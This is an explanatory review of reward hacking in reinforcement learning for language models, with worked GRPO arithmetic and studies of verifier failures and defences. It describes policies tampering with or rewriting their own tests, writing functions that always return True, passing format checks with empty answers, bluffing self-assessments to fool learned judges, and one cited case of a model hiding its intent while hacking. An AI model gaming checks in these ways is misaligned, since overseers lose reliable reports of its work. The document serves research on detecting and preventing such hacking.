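The team wrote that detailed reasoning makes reward hacking harder and also helps with inconsistent verdicts and unusual cases. For instance, Seed-Verifier only sometimes accepted 524288 as equal to 2¹⁹. The accuracy figures support the claim about difficult comparisons but provide little evidence about hacking, because the report gives no attack rates and no training run that compares the two checkers.

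Other evidence on written reasoning is mixed. When Zhao and colleagues asked judges to reason first and took the majority of five verdicts, Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. They changed only how they used existing models, whereas ByteDance trained its checker to reason about verdicts. ByteDance's claim may therefore be correct for its own checker, but asking a judge to reason first isn't a dependable defence.

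### How GRPO amplifies a false positive

If all 16 answers to a hard question are wrong and a checker accepts one of them, that answer gets an advantage of +3.87. If two of the answers had been correct and the checker had made no mistakes, each correct answer would have got +2.65. The update therefore reinforces the wrongly accepted answer about 1.5 times as strongly as it would have reinforced each correct one.

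The same mistake matters much less on an easy question. If 13 answers are correct and the checker also accepts a wrong one, each of the 14 gets only +0.38. False positives therefore influence training most on the hardest questions, where the policy produces few correct answers.

If a learned checker accepts an empty response on one question, it may accept the same response on thousands. As more rollouts in a group use that response, its GRPO advantage shrinks, reaching +1 when half of them do. Once all of them do, only a KL penalty, if the team uses one, can push the policy back towards real solutions.

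False negatives have the opposite pattern. If fifteen rollouts answer Maya's problem with "8" and a sixteenth writes "eight pounds", a strict rule gives the sixteenth an advantage of −3.87. This strongly penalizes a correct answer, but it mostly teaches the policy to write "8". Gupta and Joshi report that policies do learn these habits, such as putting answers in the box that a rule expects. Rejecting every correct answer to a question is more serious, because the policy then learns nothing from that question. In one study they cite, repairing false negatives raised the final average from 51.82% to 54.46%.

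This makes a rule with many false negatives a better training reward than its accuracy suggests. But false positives aren't always disastrous either. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors from errors that a policy can learn to trigger. If a checker makes random errors, with a false-positive rate ρ⁺ and a false-negative rate ρ⁻, the average training signal shrinks by the factor

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

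A rule that rejects 14% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones has J = 0.86. A learned checker that rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones has J = 0.90, so it should be slightly better if its errors are random. Policies can tolerate a lot of random error. In one experiment in the survey, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without the reversals. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when they reversed 30%.

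The formula fails when the policy can cause the error itself. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker wrongly rewarded responses with a particular feature. When the feature was "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When it was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy didn't exploit a feature that triggered the error only half the time.

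*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) keeps the false-positive rate fixed and varies how many of 64 questions accept the same wrong answer. Sharing a wrong answer across questions can either suppress or amplify hacking. The paper recommends testing whether a checker accepts wrong answers that the model already gives to many questions.

### When DeepSeek's claim can hold

According to DeepSeek, a language model that compares responses with a reference answer is robust against reward hacking. The collapsed runs show that such checkers are not always robust, but the ones DeepSeek used could be.

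DeepSeek's checker was a strong model that reasoned before giving its verdict, and it worked best on short answers. The fine-tuned checker in Huang and colleagues' experiments also reasoned about short answers, but it had only 1.5 billion parameters. Size alone doesn't make a checker safe, since the judge that accepted "Thought Process:" had 72 billion parameters. However, that judge saw the whole response and gave its verdict without any analysis. A simple program that requires a final answer in a box would have given "Thought Process:" a reward of 0 before the judge saw it, but it wouldn't have stopped a policy from putting "{" in the box.

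How much a checker's errors affect training also depends on the policy. If the policy already solves many of its training questions, most of its reward comes from correct answers, and a rare false positive has less influence. If it almost never writes the text that triggers an error in the checker, it may finish training without discovering the exploit. A checker can therefore look robust in training even though someone searching for its weaknesses would find them quickly.

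R1's checker only filtered responses for fine-tuning, and DeepSeek's observation is credible for that use. If a checker supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, even a few runs without a collapse would be weak evidence that it is robust, because half of Li and colleagues' runs on MATH finished without one against a plainly exploitable judge.

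## Can rule-based rewards be hacked too?

Policies can hack rule-based rewards too. Clever wording can't make a program accept "{" as equal to 0.3, but the program checks only part of what its designers want, so a policy can earn the reward while neglecting the rest. In published experiments, policies have rewritten the tests that graded them and met format rules with almost empty responses. People can find and close many of these gaps by inspecting the rule, but inspection doesn't help when unsound reasoning ends in the right answer, because the rule is then working as intended.

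### Correct answers from unsound reasoning

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 9,000 mathematics problems, with an answer check as its only reward. They examined its correct answers on four benchmarks, using an automated analysis to suggest ways the reasoning could be unsound. After reviewing the solutions by hand, they settled on six.

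A model can reach the correct answer by numerical coincidence, such as cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. It can also jump to the correct result without a valid derivation, which researchers have called a Miracle Step. One problem asked for every pair of functions that satisfies an equation. The model tried two pairs that failed, wrote down the correct pair without explanation, checked it only for n = 1 and declared it the only solution.

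The answers may come from memory. The team made the model answer without any working and collected its top 64 candidates. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one 6.4% of the time. The model's candidates included the correct answer for 83% of problems with a Miracle Step and 63% of those with other kinds of unsound solution. The team considers memorisation from pretraining a likely cause but notes that the evidence is only correlational. Kimi's filter for guessable questions uses only eight attempts, so it would probably miss many of these problems.

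Stronger models also reach correct answers through unsound reasoning. The team collected 32 questions that its own model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. On these questions, GPT-5 used unsound reasoning for 4 of its 29 correct answers, and o4-mini did so for 12 of its 25. The rates are probably lower on ordinary questions, since the team chose these because its own model's reasoning on them was unsound.

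To reward sound reasoning, Mang and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each problem and score sample solutions against it from 0 to 10. They trained a four-billion-parameter model to predict those scores, then used its predictions as the reward in place of the answer check. They measured the result with Verified Pass@1024, the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 samples has both the correct answer and reasoning that Gemini judges sound. On AIME 2024, that share rose from 26.7% with the answer check to 62.6% with the rubric scores. Miracle Steps fell by 71%.

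Most of that rise came from reaching more correct final answers. Judged by final answers alone, Pass@1024 rose from 57.9% to 83.9%, so the gap between the two measures only shrank from 31.2 to 21.3 points. Gemini also supplied the scores behind the reward and then graded the results, which could favour a policy that had learned what Gemini scores highly. A comparison with human grading found no such bias. But a problem counts as solved if just one of its 1,024 solutions is wrongly accepted, so even rare grading mistakes can inflate both figures.

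The rubric model, proposed as a remedy, is itself a learned reward. In the team's tests, 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks were unsound, and a policy could learn to exploit such errors. The rubric model also stayed fixed during training, which the team lists as a limitation. Training ran for 200 steps without a collapse, but that may be too short to rule one out, since one of Cheng and colleagues' policies collapsed later than that.

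A model's reasoning can also be irrelevant to its answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 40 tasks with rule-based rewards. They cut off its reasoning at successive points and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed. On 19 of the tasks, the reasoning affected the answer less after training than before. Where the trained model's reasoning was vague and had little effect, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. This is a failure only if the designers wanted reasoning that explains the answer, which the training did not reward.

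### Tests that accept wrong programs

DeepSeek noted in 2024 that test suites with too few tests pass some wrong programs. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how much this harms training, having fixed the main analyses in advance. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short Python problems, using either the original suites of about three tests per problem or separate suites of about 105. Each version was trained five times, for 400 steps per run.

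The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points. About half of the 2,821 programs that passed them but failed the stronger tests had real bugs. Yet on new problems, the policies trained with the stronger tests did only 0.2 points better than those trained with the weak ones. The share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. The policies seem to have been rewarded for mistakes they would have made anyway, without learning to exploit the tests. Larger models or longer runs might behave differently.

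Zhang could also predict on which problems incorrect programs would be rewarded. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted those that passed only the weak tests. This count correlated at 0.80 with the rewards given to incorrect programs.

### Policies that change the tests

A policy that can edit the tests has an easier way to earn the reward. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of OpenAI and Anthropic models that did this. By their account, an OpenAI model rewrote grading scripts in coding tasks, then learned to hide its intentions while continuing to hack. Claude models that learned to hack coding tasks later sabotaged safety-related code in unrelated settings. Khalifa and colleagues give no rates for test tampering in either company's production training, but they built a small environment where anyone can measure it.

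The policy has to combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, using each number exactly once. It returns one file with its expression and another with the test. The visible reward is 1 if the returned test accepts the expression. A true reward, which the policy never trains on, checks the expression against the original problem. Given 6, 83, 96 and 10 with a target of 57, a correct answer is 83 − 96/6 − 10. One trained policy didn't find a correct answer and changed the target to 175, which it could reach. Another replaced the test with a function that always returned True.

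The team first trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone. Two learned to hack, and the other six got better at the real task. The team then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions by o4-mini before reinforcement learning, keeping only solutions that passed the visible test. This filter let through some solutions that passed by tampering with the test, which made up about 1.2% of the data, or fewer than 200 examples. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had not learned to hack before, ended up hacking more than 96% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B still almost never hacked.

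The hacking carried over to ordinary programming problems. On HumanEval, a standard set of Python tasks, the team showed the models up to three tests per problem and had another model identify hacks among the solutions that passed. The hacking rate rose from 4% before any training to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On harder problems from LeetCode, the rates after training were 10% to 14%. One task was to find the largest number below n that divides n. The visible tests used 3 and 7, for which the correct answer is 1, so the model wrote a function that always returned 1.

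These rates probably overstate the risk in a more careful setup. The prompt asked for edited versions of both files and said that only a passing test would earn a reward, which comes close to suggesting the hack. Making the test file read-only would prevent this kind of tampering, but the policy could still special-case any tests it can see.

Removing the hacked examples before fine-tuning kept hacking near zero and gave the best performance on the real task. Reducing the reward for detected hacks also helped, and a program can detect them here by comparing the returned files with the originals. But GRPO can cancel a partial penalty because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of eight rollouts hacks for a reward of 0.25 while the others fail and get 0, the hack gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had earned the full reward. So on questions that the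 policy can't solve honestly, the penalty has no effect unless it removes the whole reward.

### Rules that only list the examples

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied how a model can exploit a checker without tampering. The model reads descriptions of trains travelling east or west and has to write a logical rule that explains their directions. If train 0 has a red car and goes east while train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a good rule is "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker applies the rule to the same trains and compares the directions, so a response that just states "train 0 goes east" passes without containing any rule.

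The team detects this shortcut by giving every train and car a new name and running the check again. The rule about red cars still works, but a statement about train 0 no longer refers to anything.

GPT-5 nano took the shortcut on 184 of the 250 hardest tasks and found a real rule on 3% of them. GPT-5 took the shortcut once and solved half of the tasks. GPT-5 mini took it on none of 1,000 tasks at low reasoning effort, but on 84 at high effort. Some responses presented the list as a rule, but named particular cars instead of a general property.

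The team found no shortcuts in models trained without reinforcement learning from rule-based rewards, such as GPT-4o, and concluded that this kind of reinforcement learning caused the shortcuts in other models. The comparison is weak evidence, because the models differ in many other ways and the team had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Two OLMo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI were trained with rule-based rewards and also took no shortcuts.

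A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence that rule-based rewards can be hacked. The team trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with the original check and one with the stricter check that uses new names. Around step 250, the first copy's score on the original check began to diverge from its score on the stricter one, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. The second copy showed almost no gap. The hack therefore came from a flaw in the original rule, and changing the rule was enough to prevent it.

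### Format rules met without substance

Some instructions are easy for a program to check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a poor response can pass such a check. When one request required the response to contain exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which fully met the requirement. Three language models rated this response 2 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same request without the requirement.

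Training on such checks makes the problem worse. Across five model configurations, rewarding only the format rules raised the score for meeting them from 27.0 to 44.9 out of 100, while the average quality rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

The team's fix scores each response with the model as it was before reinforcement learning. A response earns a small bonus if that model, given the bare request, assigns it about the same likelihood as the model's own earlier responses. This kept quality at 4.59 but lost more than half of the gain on the format rules. The bonus also needs an upper limit, because it brings a neural network into the reward that policies can exploit. When the team rewarded likelihood without a limit, policies learned to repeat phrases, because repetition is easy to predict.

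The same pattern appears in released models. Yoon and colleagues compared three OLMo 3 models before and after their reinforcement learning stage, which included format rules. All three got better at meeting the rules and worse at answering the request. The stage covered other tasks too, so the format rewards may not explain the whole decline. On 1,000 train tasks, Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts from the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 but 13 from OLMo 3.1, which had more reinforcement learning. The rate is low and the comparison covers only one pair of models, but the result fits the team's controlled experiment.

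### Wrong answers that many questions accept

Zhang's policies didn't learn to exploit weak tests, but Khalifa and colleagues' policies learned to rewrite them almost every time. *Wrong the Same Way* suggests that the difference may come from how many questions a hack works on.

Suppose a policy's average reward is 0.6, and some questions accept a particular wrong answer. Without GRPO's division, that answer gets an advantage of 1 − 0.6 = +0.4 where the checker accepts it and 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 where the checker rejects it. If a share u of the questions accept it and the policy writes it equally often on all of them, the average push is

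u × 0.4 − (1 − u) × 0.6 = u − 0.6

The wrong answer therefore tends to spread only if it is marked correct on more than 60% of the questions. Training on every question updates the same weights, so when the answer is marked wrong on some questions, the model also becomes less likely to give it on the others.

The experiment trained a tiny network of about 100,000 parameters on single-digit multiplication. For each of 64 questions, the reward rule accepted one wrong answer as well as the correct one. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the probability the network gave to rewarded answers was on wrong ones. Training lowered this share to 2.5% when the accepted wrong answer was different for each question. When it was the same for all of them, the share after training averaged 16% and ranged from 2% to 56% over ten runs. At three times the learning rate, hacking of the shared answer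 increased in all ten runs. When each question had its own copy of the network, the number of questions that shared a wrong answer made almost no difference.

The researchers compared two ways of repairing a checker, each removing the same number of accepted errors. One targeted the shared wrong answer and the other targeted the separate ones. Fixing the shared answer left the policy 8 points more accurate than fixing the separate ones did at the lower learning rate, and 38 points more accurate at the higher one. Nobody has yet tested whether this explains the results with larger language models, but it is plausible, because a test that always returns True works on every problem, while a bug in one test suite helps on only one.

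### Which failures inspection can find

Reading the setup of *Countdown-Code* is enough to see that the policy controls its own test, but automated trials may reveal less obvious bugs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing a checker before training, which means running it on many unusual inputs to see what it wrongly accepts. Repairing the rule can then exclude an exploit completely. For example, once the trains have new names, no phrasing of "train 0 goes east" will pass. Repairs to learned checkers are less reliable, since a new search still fooled the judges that Li and colleagues had repaired.

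Unsound reasoning is a different problem because a check can reward it without having a bug. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves, for the setting it models, that even the complete training record gives no advantage in detecting errors that the checker accepts, so someone has to judge a sample of responses independently. If the reward itself has to reflect soundness, the usual choice is a learned judge, which the policy may then hack.

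The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) argues that rule-based rewards seem robust because they are objective, but are narrow. In its classification, policies typically exploit learned rewards through surface features such as length and flattery, or through the judge's blind spots. They exploit rule-based rewards by fabricating the reasoning behind an answer or by tampering with the tests.

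The harm from hacking also depends on the rule. A policy that hacks a comparison with a hidden reference answer must still answer the training questions correctly, though its reasoning may be worthless. Weak tests and format rules don't guarantee correct answers, and a test that the policy can edit provides no assurance at all. Reward hacking is therefore a good reason to prefer a rule for problems with short, known answers, as DeepSeek did for mathematics, but a much weaker reason when the rule captures only a small part of the task.

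## Why do teams use generative reward models for open-ended tasks?

Teams use generative reward models for open-ended tasks because no program can tell whether an essay is good or advice is sound, while a language model can at least judge them against written criteria. DeepSeek limited R1's preference rewards to 400 steps, but by 2026 its newest model was judging its own responses to open-ended tasks. DeepSeek had also begun to train on mathematical proofs, which it had left out of R1's training, and a learned judge provided the main reward. The teams describe several defences against reward hacking but have published little evidence of how well most of them work.

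### Options without a reference answer

A eulogy, advice on a rent dispute and a report on battery recycling have no reference answers. In its 2025 announcement of the K2 model, Kimi contrasted mathematics and competition programming with writing a research report, which is "usually viewed as non-verifiable". *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, adds that the criteria for a good response are more varied and complex in general domains than in mathematics or code.

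A team can leave open-ended tasks out of reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, or teach them through supervised examples, as it mostly did with R1. Supervised training provides no score to hack, but the policy learns only from examples of good writing and gets no feedback on its own responses, so it doesn't learn which of its habits are bad.

A team needs a learned judge to give the policy that feedback. The traditional choice is a scalar reward model, which learns from people's preferences and outputs a single number. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) notes that such a model needs extensive human annotation. A scalar model also gives the same response the same score every time, so running it again adds no information. A generative reward model can follow criteria written for the specific request, and it writes a different judgement each time, so a team can combine several. Its main drawback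 is the compute needed to write a critique of every rollout.

### A rubric that a bluff can beat

Consider a request for an email of at most 60 words that asks a neighbour to turn down his music. The rubric has five items, each worth one point:

- The email asks for something specific.
- It gives the writer's reason.
- It is friendly.
- It offers the neighbour something in return.
- It has at most 60 words.

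An honest attempt reads, "Hi Tom, I start work at six and can hear your music until midnight. Could you turn it down after ten on weeknights? Thanks, Ana." It scores 4 because it doesn't offer Tom anything.

One bluffing email reads, "Hi Tom, hope you're well! I'm writing about the music. This friendly email makes a clear request, explains my reasons and offers a fair compromise. Best wishes, Ana." It is friendly and short, but it contains no request, reason or offer, so it deserves a score of 2. A judge that counts the third sentence as evidence of them gives it a 5.

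If seven of eight rollouts are honest emails and one is the bluff, the fooled judge's mean score is 4.125. The bluff scores 0.875 above the mean, and each honest email scores 0.125 below it. With an accurate judge, the bluff would have scored 1.75 below the mean and each honest email 0.25 above it. If GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, the bluff's one-point lead becomes an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single correct answer would get among seven wrong ones.

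A program can check the last item by counting words, so a team doesn't have to rely on the judge for it. The other four require a judge that reads the response, and defences against reward hacking differ in how they try to make that judge harder to fool.

### DeepSeek-GRM: criteria, critiques and votes

In April 2025, Liu and colleagues introduced DeepSeek-GRM, a judge built for general requests, where there is no rule to apply. Given a request and one or more responses, it writes a few principles suited to the request, much like the items of a rubric. It then critiques the responses against these principles and gives each a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

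A preliminary experiment showed that the judges needed better principles than the ones they wrote themselves. The team had GPT-4o write principles and kept those that led it to the right verdict. With these, a judge based on Google's Gemma-2-27B improved from 59.1 to 68.0 on a set of difficult chat comparisons, and GPT-4o improved from 76.1 to 77.8. With principles they wrote themselves, Gemma reached only 64.0 and GPT-4o slipped to 75.9. The team used the known verdicts to select principles, so 68.0 is a measure of what good principles could achieve, and a judge without those verdicts would probably do worse.

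The team's training method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning, has two phases that teach the judge to write better principles and critiques. In the first, supervised phase, the team samples several judgements of each example in a preference dataset, throws out those that disagree with the known verdict, and skips examples that the model always gets right. The model rarely finds the right verdict on some hard examples, so the team may also tell it which response is best and ask for a judgement that fits. With this hint, the model sometimes took a shortcut in its critique, especially on reasoning tasks. The team saw this as a reason to add reinforcement learning.

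In the second phase, the judge becomes the policy, and a rule determines its reward. The judge gets +1 if it gives the best response strictly the highest score and −1 otherwise. When there is only one response, its score has to match the label exactly. DeepSeek therefore trained its learned judge with the same kind of reward as R1-Zero, using a known preference as the reference answer. Instead of a format reward, the team used a larger KL coefficient to keep the format intact and "avoid severe biases".

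This rule has the same gap as the check on Maya's change, because it checks only the verdict. The honest email to Tom is three words shorter than the bluff, so a judge that ranked it higher only because it was shorter would earn +1, whatever the judge wrote in its critique.

The trained judge can write up to 32 separate judgements of the same responses, with the responses in shuffled order, and add up the scores. The totals distinguish responses more finely than a single score from 1 to 10, which is useful in GRPO because the policy learns nothing from a group of responses with equal scores. The team also trained a meta reward model, a scalar model that estimates whether each set of principles and critiques is correct, to guide how the scores are combined.

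Voting helps most with random errors. Suppose the reward model detects the bluff in 30% of its judgements and scores it 2, but scores it 5 in the rest. The bluff's average score is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.1, which is still higher than the honest email's 4. The meta reward model could correct this if it identified the critiques that missed the bluff as wrong, but it is also a learned model with its own weaknesses.

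Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-GRM beat existing methods on several reward model benchmarks, and that sampling more judgements from the 27-billion-parameter version could help more than using a larger model. They acknowledge problems with efficiency and on some tasks. In their comparison, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, an ordinary scalar model, scored 94.1 on the popular Reward Bench but 56.6 on a different test of preferences, where GPT-4o scored 67.1. These benchmarks use fixed sets of responses, so they don't show what a policy would learn to exploit in DeepSeek-GRM.

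### DeepSeekMath-V2: a checker for the checker

Writing a proof is open-ended in that a theorem can have many correct proofs, so a program can't grade one by comparing it with a reference. But mathematicians can usually agree on whether a proof works, which makes proofs a good test for a learned judge.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a DeepSeek model to write proofs in ordinary language. They argued that rewarding correct final answers can reward faulty reasoning, and that it can't be done when the task is to produce the reasoning itself. Their judge, the verifier, receives the problem, the proof and a general rubric, but no reference solution. It lists the flaws it finds, then scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the logic is sound but details are wrong or missing, and 0 if it has a fatal error.

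To train the verifier, the team collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. If s is the mathematician's score and s′ the verifier's, a verifier that uses the right format gets

reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

The team noticed that this reward left a "critical vulnerability". A verifier could give a flawed proof the right score, invent the flaws it listed, and still get full reward. The same weakness lets a model earn reward for a correct answer reached through unsound reasoning, but here it affects the verifier.

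To fix this, the team used mathematicians' ratings of the verifier's analyses to train a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. If the verifier correctly scores a proof 0 but bases this entirely on an error that doesn't exist, its reward falls from 1 to 0. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier produced these quality figures and also supplied part of the reward, so the verifier may have partly learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly.

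The policy that wrote the proofs had a different fault. When the team asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. This is very close to the bluff in the email, and the team answered it by paying for an accurate self-assessment. For a response in the right format,

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

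where s is now the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the policy's own score, and m is the meta-verification mark for the self-assessment. The table gives some results.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Policy's self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, with a good analysis | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, with the flaws described accurately | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | At most 0.50 |
| 0 | 0, with the flaws described accurately | 0.24 |
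| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The policy gets 0.24 more reward for admitting a fatal error than for denying it, and much more than either for a correct proof, so it does best by finding and fixing its mistakes. But this defence depends on the verifier. If the verifier wrongly gives a flawed proof a score of 1, a policy that calls the proof perfect can get the full reward.

The team therefore kept retraining the verifier on the policy's new proofs. To label each proof, the verifier writes several independent analyses. Each analysis that reports a flaw goes through several meta-verification checks, and it counts as valid if a majority of them confirm it. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, that score becomes the proof's label. If no analysis finds a genuine flaw, the proof is labelled 1. The team discards the remaining cases or sends them to experts. In the last two rounds of training,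 this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and quality checks showed that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

This procedure handles the bluff in the email much better than a vote. If the judge has a 30% chance of noticing in each judgement that there is no offer, the chance that it notices at least once in eight judgements is 1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 94%. To confirm the objection, a second checker only has to look for the offer in three short sentences. If one confirmed objection is enough, the bluff gets a 2, although most of the judgements gave it a 5. The rollout has already earned its reward by then, so the new label protects the policy only after the judge has learned from it.

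The method also suits factual rubric items better than subjective ones. A reader can check whether an email contains an offer, but a harsh reader can always call an email unfriendly, and a second reader may well agree. Taking the lowest confirmed score could then teach the policy to write bland emails that are hard to object to.

The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians who had no part in the reward graded its best proofs, so these results are among the strongest for any policy trained against a learned judge without reference answers. But the team found the proofs with a search that started with 64 proofs per problem and checked each one 64 times. That search can filter out proofs that exploit a weakness in a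 single judgement, so the results don't show how often the policy writes such proofs.

### DeepSeek-V3.2: a rubric for every prompt

DeepSeek trained its general-purpose models with rule-based rewards on some tasks and learned judges on others. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), reasoning and agent tasks used a rule-based outcome reward, a length penalty, and a reward for consistent language. General tasks used a generative reward model with a separate rubric for each prompt.

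Writing a separate rubric for each prompt makes the criteria more precise. "Offers the neighbour something in return" is easier to judge than "is helpful", and an exploit of one badly worded item works only on that prompt. *Wrong the Same Way* found that errors in its small network spread less when the accepted wrong answer was different for each question, which is some reason to prefer rubrics that differ. But the same model applies all the rubrics. If it treats claims like the one in the email as true, a policy can use the same trick on every prompt.

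The quality of the rubrics also matters. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model that writes rubrics for research reports. On a benchmark of such reports, an agent trained with these rubrics did better on every measure than agents trained with either general rubrics written by people or rubrics from GPT-5.

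DeepSeek also trained V3.2 against its learned judge for much longer than it had trained R1 against one. It combined reasoning, agent and general tasks in one stage of reinforcement learning that lasted thousands of steps. DeepSeek said that using a single stage balances different skills and avoids catastrophic forgetting, in which later training destroys what a model learned earlier. It didn't mention reward hacking when describing this stage, though it had given that as the reason for keeping R1's preference rewards brief.

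The combined stage may itself be a defence against reward hacking. If a policy gets worse at programming while it learns to raise the judge's scores, the rule-based rewards for code immediately push against the decline. This would limit the kind of damage seen in R1's Codeforces curve, but it wouldn't stop the policy from learning to write bluffing emails. DeepSeek also found that different domains benefit from different KL penalties, and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none. A team could therefore keep a stronger penalty for the tasks with a learned judge.

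DeepSeek trained an experimental variant, V3.2-Speciale, only on reasoning data. To train this general reasoning model on proofs, DeepSeek used the data and reward method of *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a specialised mathematics model trained with a learned reward.

### DeepSeek-V4: the policy as its own judge

For V4, DeepSeek kept rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify and stopped using scalar reward models entirely. For tasks that are harder to verify, a generative reward model scores the responses using rubrics. The policy itself serves as this reward model, and reinforcement learning trains it both to write responses and to score them.

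The team claims that this makes the scoring "highly robust", because the model can apply its own reasoning when it judges, and that a small but diverse set of human annotations is enough. It reports no attack rates or reward curves to support this. The argument is still somewhat plausible, because a fixed judge can become less accurate as the policy changes, as Cui and colleagues found when they froze a process reward model. A judge that shares the policy's weights changes with the policy and is never much less capable than it.

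But the network has the same blind spots when it writes and when it grades, whereas a separate judge might have different ones. If the network can't distinguish announcing an offer from making one, it will write the bluff and then give it a score of 5. Human annotations could correct this, but only if they include such cases, and a minimal set is less likely to.

DeepSeek also changed where in training it uses the learned reward. It trained a separate specialist model for each domain, such as mathematics, coding or instruction following. The final model then generated its own responses and learned to match the specialists' probabilities for every token, by minimising a weighted sum of its KL divergences from more than ten specialists. This method, called on-policy distillation, replaced the combined reinforcement learning stage used for V3.2.

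DeepSeek trained separate specialist models and then taught a final model to imitate them, to avoid the loss of performance that often comes with merging models or mixing tasks in one run. Separate training should also limit the damage from reward hacking, because a writing specialist that exploits its judge can't make the coding specialist worse at code. However, the final model could still copy the exploit along with the writing skill.

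### Kimi K2: a critic that learns from checkable tasks

The Kimi team had used self-judging a year before V4. For K2, it kept checkable rewards for mathematics, science, logic puzzles and code. A program checked whether responses followed instructions such as a word limit, and a language model checked vaguer instructions. A further layer, the "hack-check", was meant to catch the bluff, in which a response claims to have followed an instruction without doing so. The team did not report how many such responses the layer caught or missed.

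For creative writing and open-ended questions, Kimi had K2 act "as its own critic". K2 first learned to judge from preference data. During reinforcement learning, it then compared its own responses in pairs, using three sets of rubrics. The core set covers clarity, natural conversation and an objective tone. Human annotators wrote a second set for particular kinds of request. The third, meant to eliminate reward hacking, forbids a response from opening with a compliment to the user or the question, and from explaining why it is good or how it has met the request.

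The bluff breaks the second of these rules, so it should lose to the honest email. But a small change would get around the rule. "I'm sure we can find a compromise that suits us both" suggests an offer without making one, and it contains no self-praise. The rule bans one way of misleading the judge, and a policy trained against that judge may find others.

The K2 team disclosed that its rubrics can favour confident responses even when a question is ambiguous or subjective. The rule against self-assessment, which defends against one kind of hack, also penalises disclaimers such as "I might be wrong", and the core rubric rewards one clear answer. K2 may therefore overstate its certainty. A policy can exploit this new bias towards confidence by sounding sure of everything.

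K2's other defence is to keep training the critic on rollouts from prompts with checkable answers, where a program has established which response is right. The team argued that this grounds the critic's more subjective judgements and keeps them in step with the policy as it changes.

This is plausible where good writing depends on facts or logic. A critic trained on many confident but wrong mathematical solutions might learn to discount a response's claims about itself, which would help with the bluff. It is much less clear how training on mathematics would help it judge whether an email sounds friendly. The team reports no comparison with a critic that had stopped learning, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

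K2 also had a token limit for each type of task. The training code cut off and penalised responses that exceeded the limit, which prevents a policy from gaining much by padding. In July 2025, K2 was the top open model and fifth overall in a public ranking based on more than 3,000 blind votes by users. The critic had no influence on those votes, so the ranking is decent evidence that self-judging hadn't ruined K2's general responses. The ranking can't show whether the critic improved them, because K2's other training affected them too.

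Moonshot has continued to use reinforcement learning for general tasks. *Kimi K3* (2026), which introduces a successor with 2.8 trillion parameters, presents this as a highlight of the model's post-training.

### Qwen3's three rewards and MiniMax-M1's length bias

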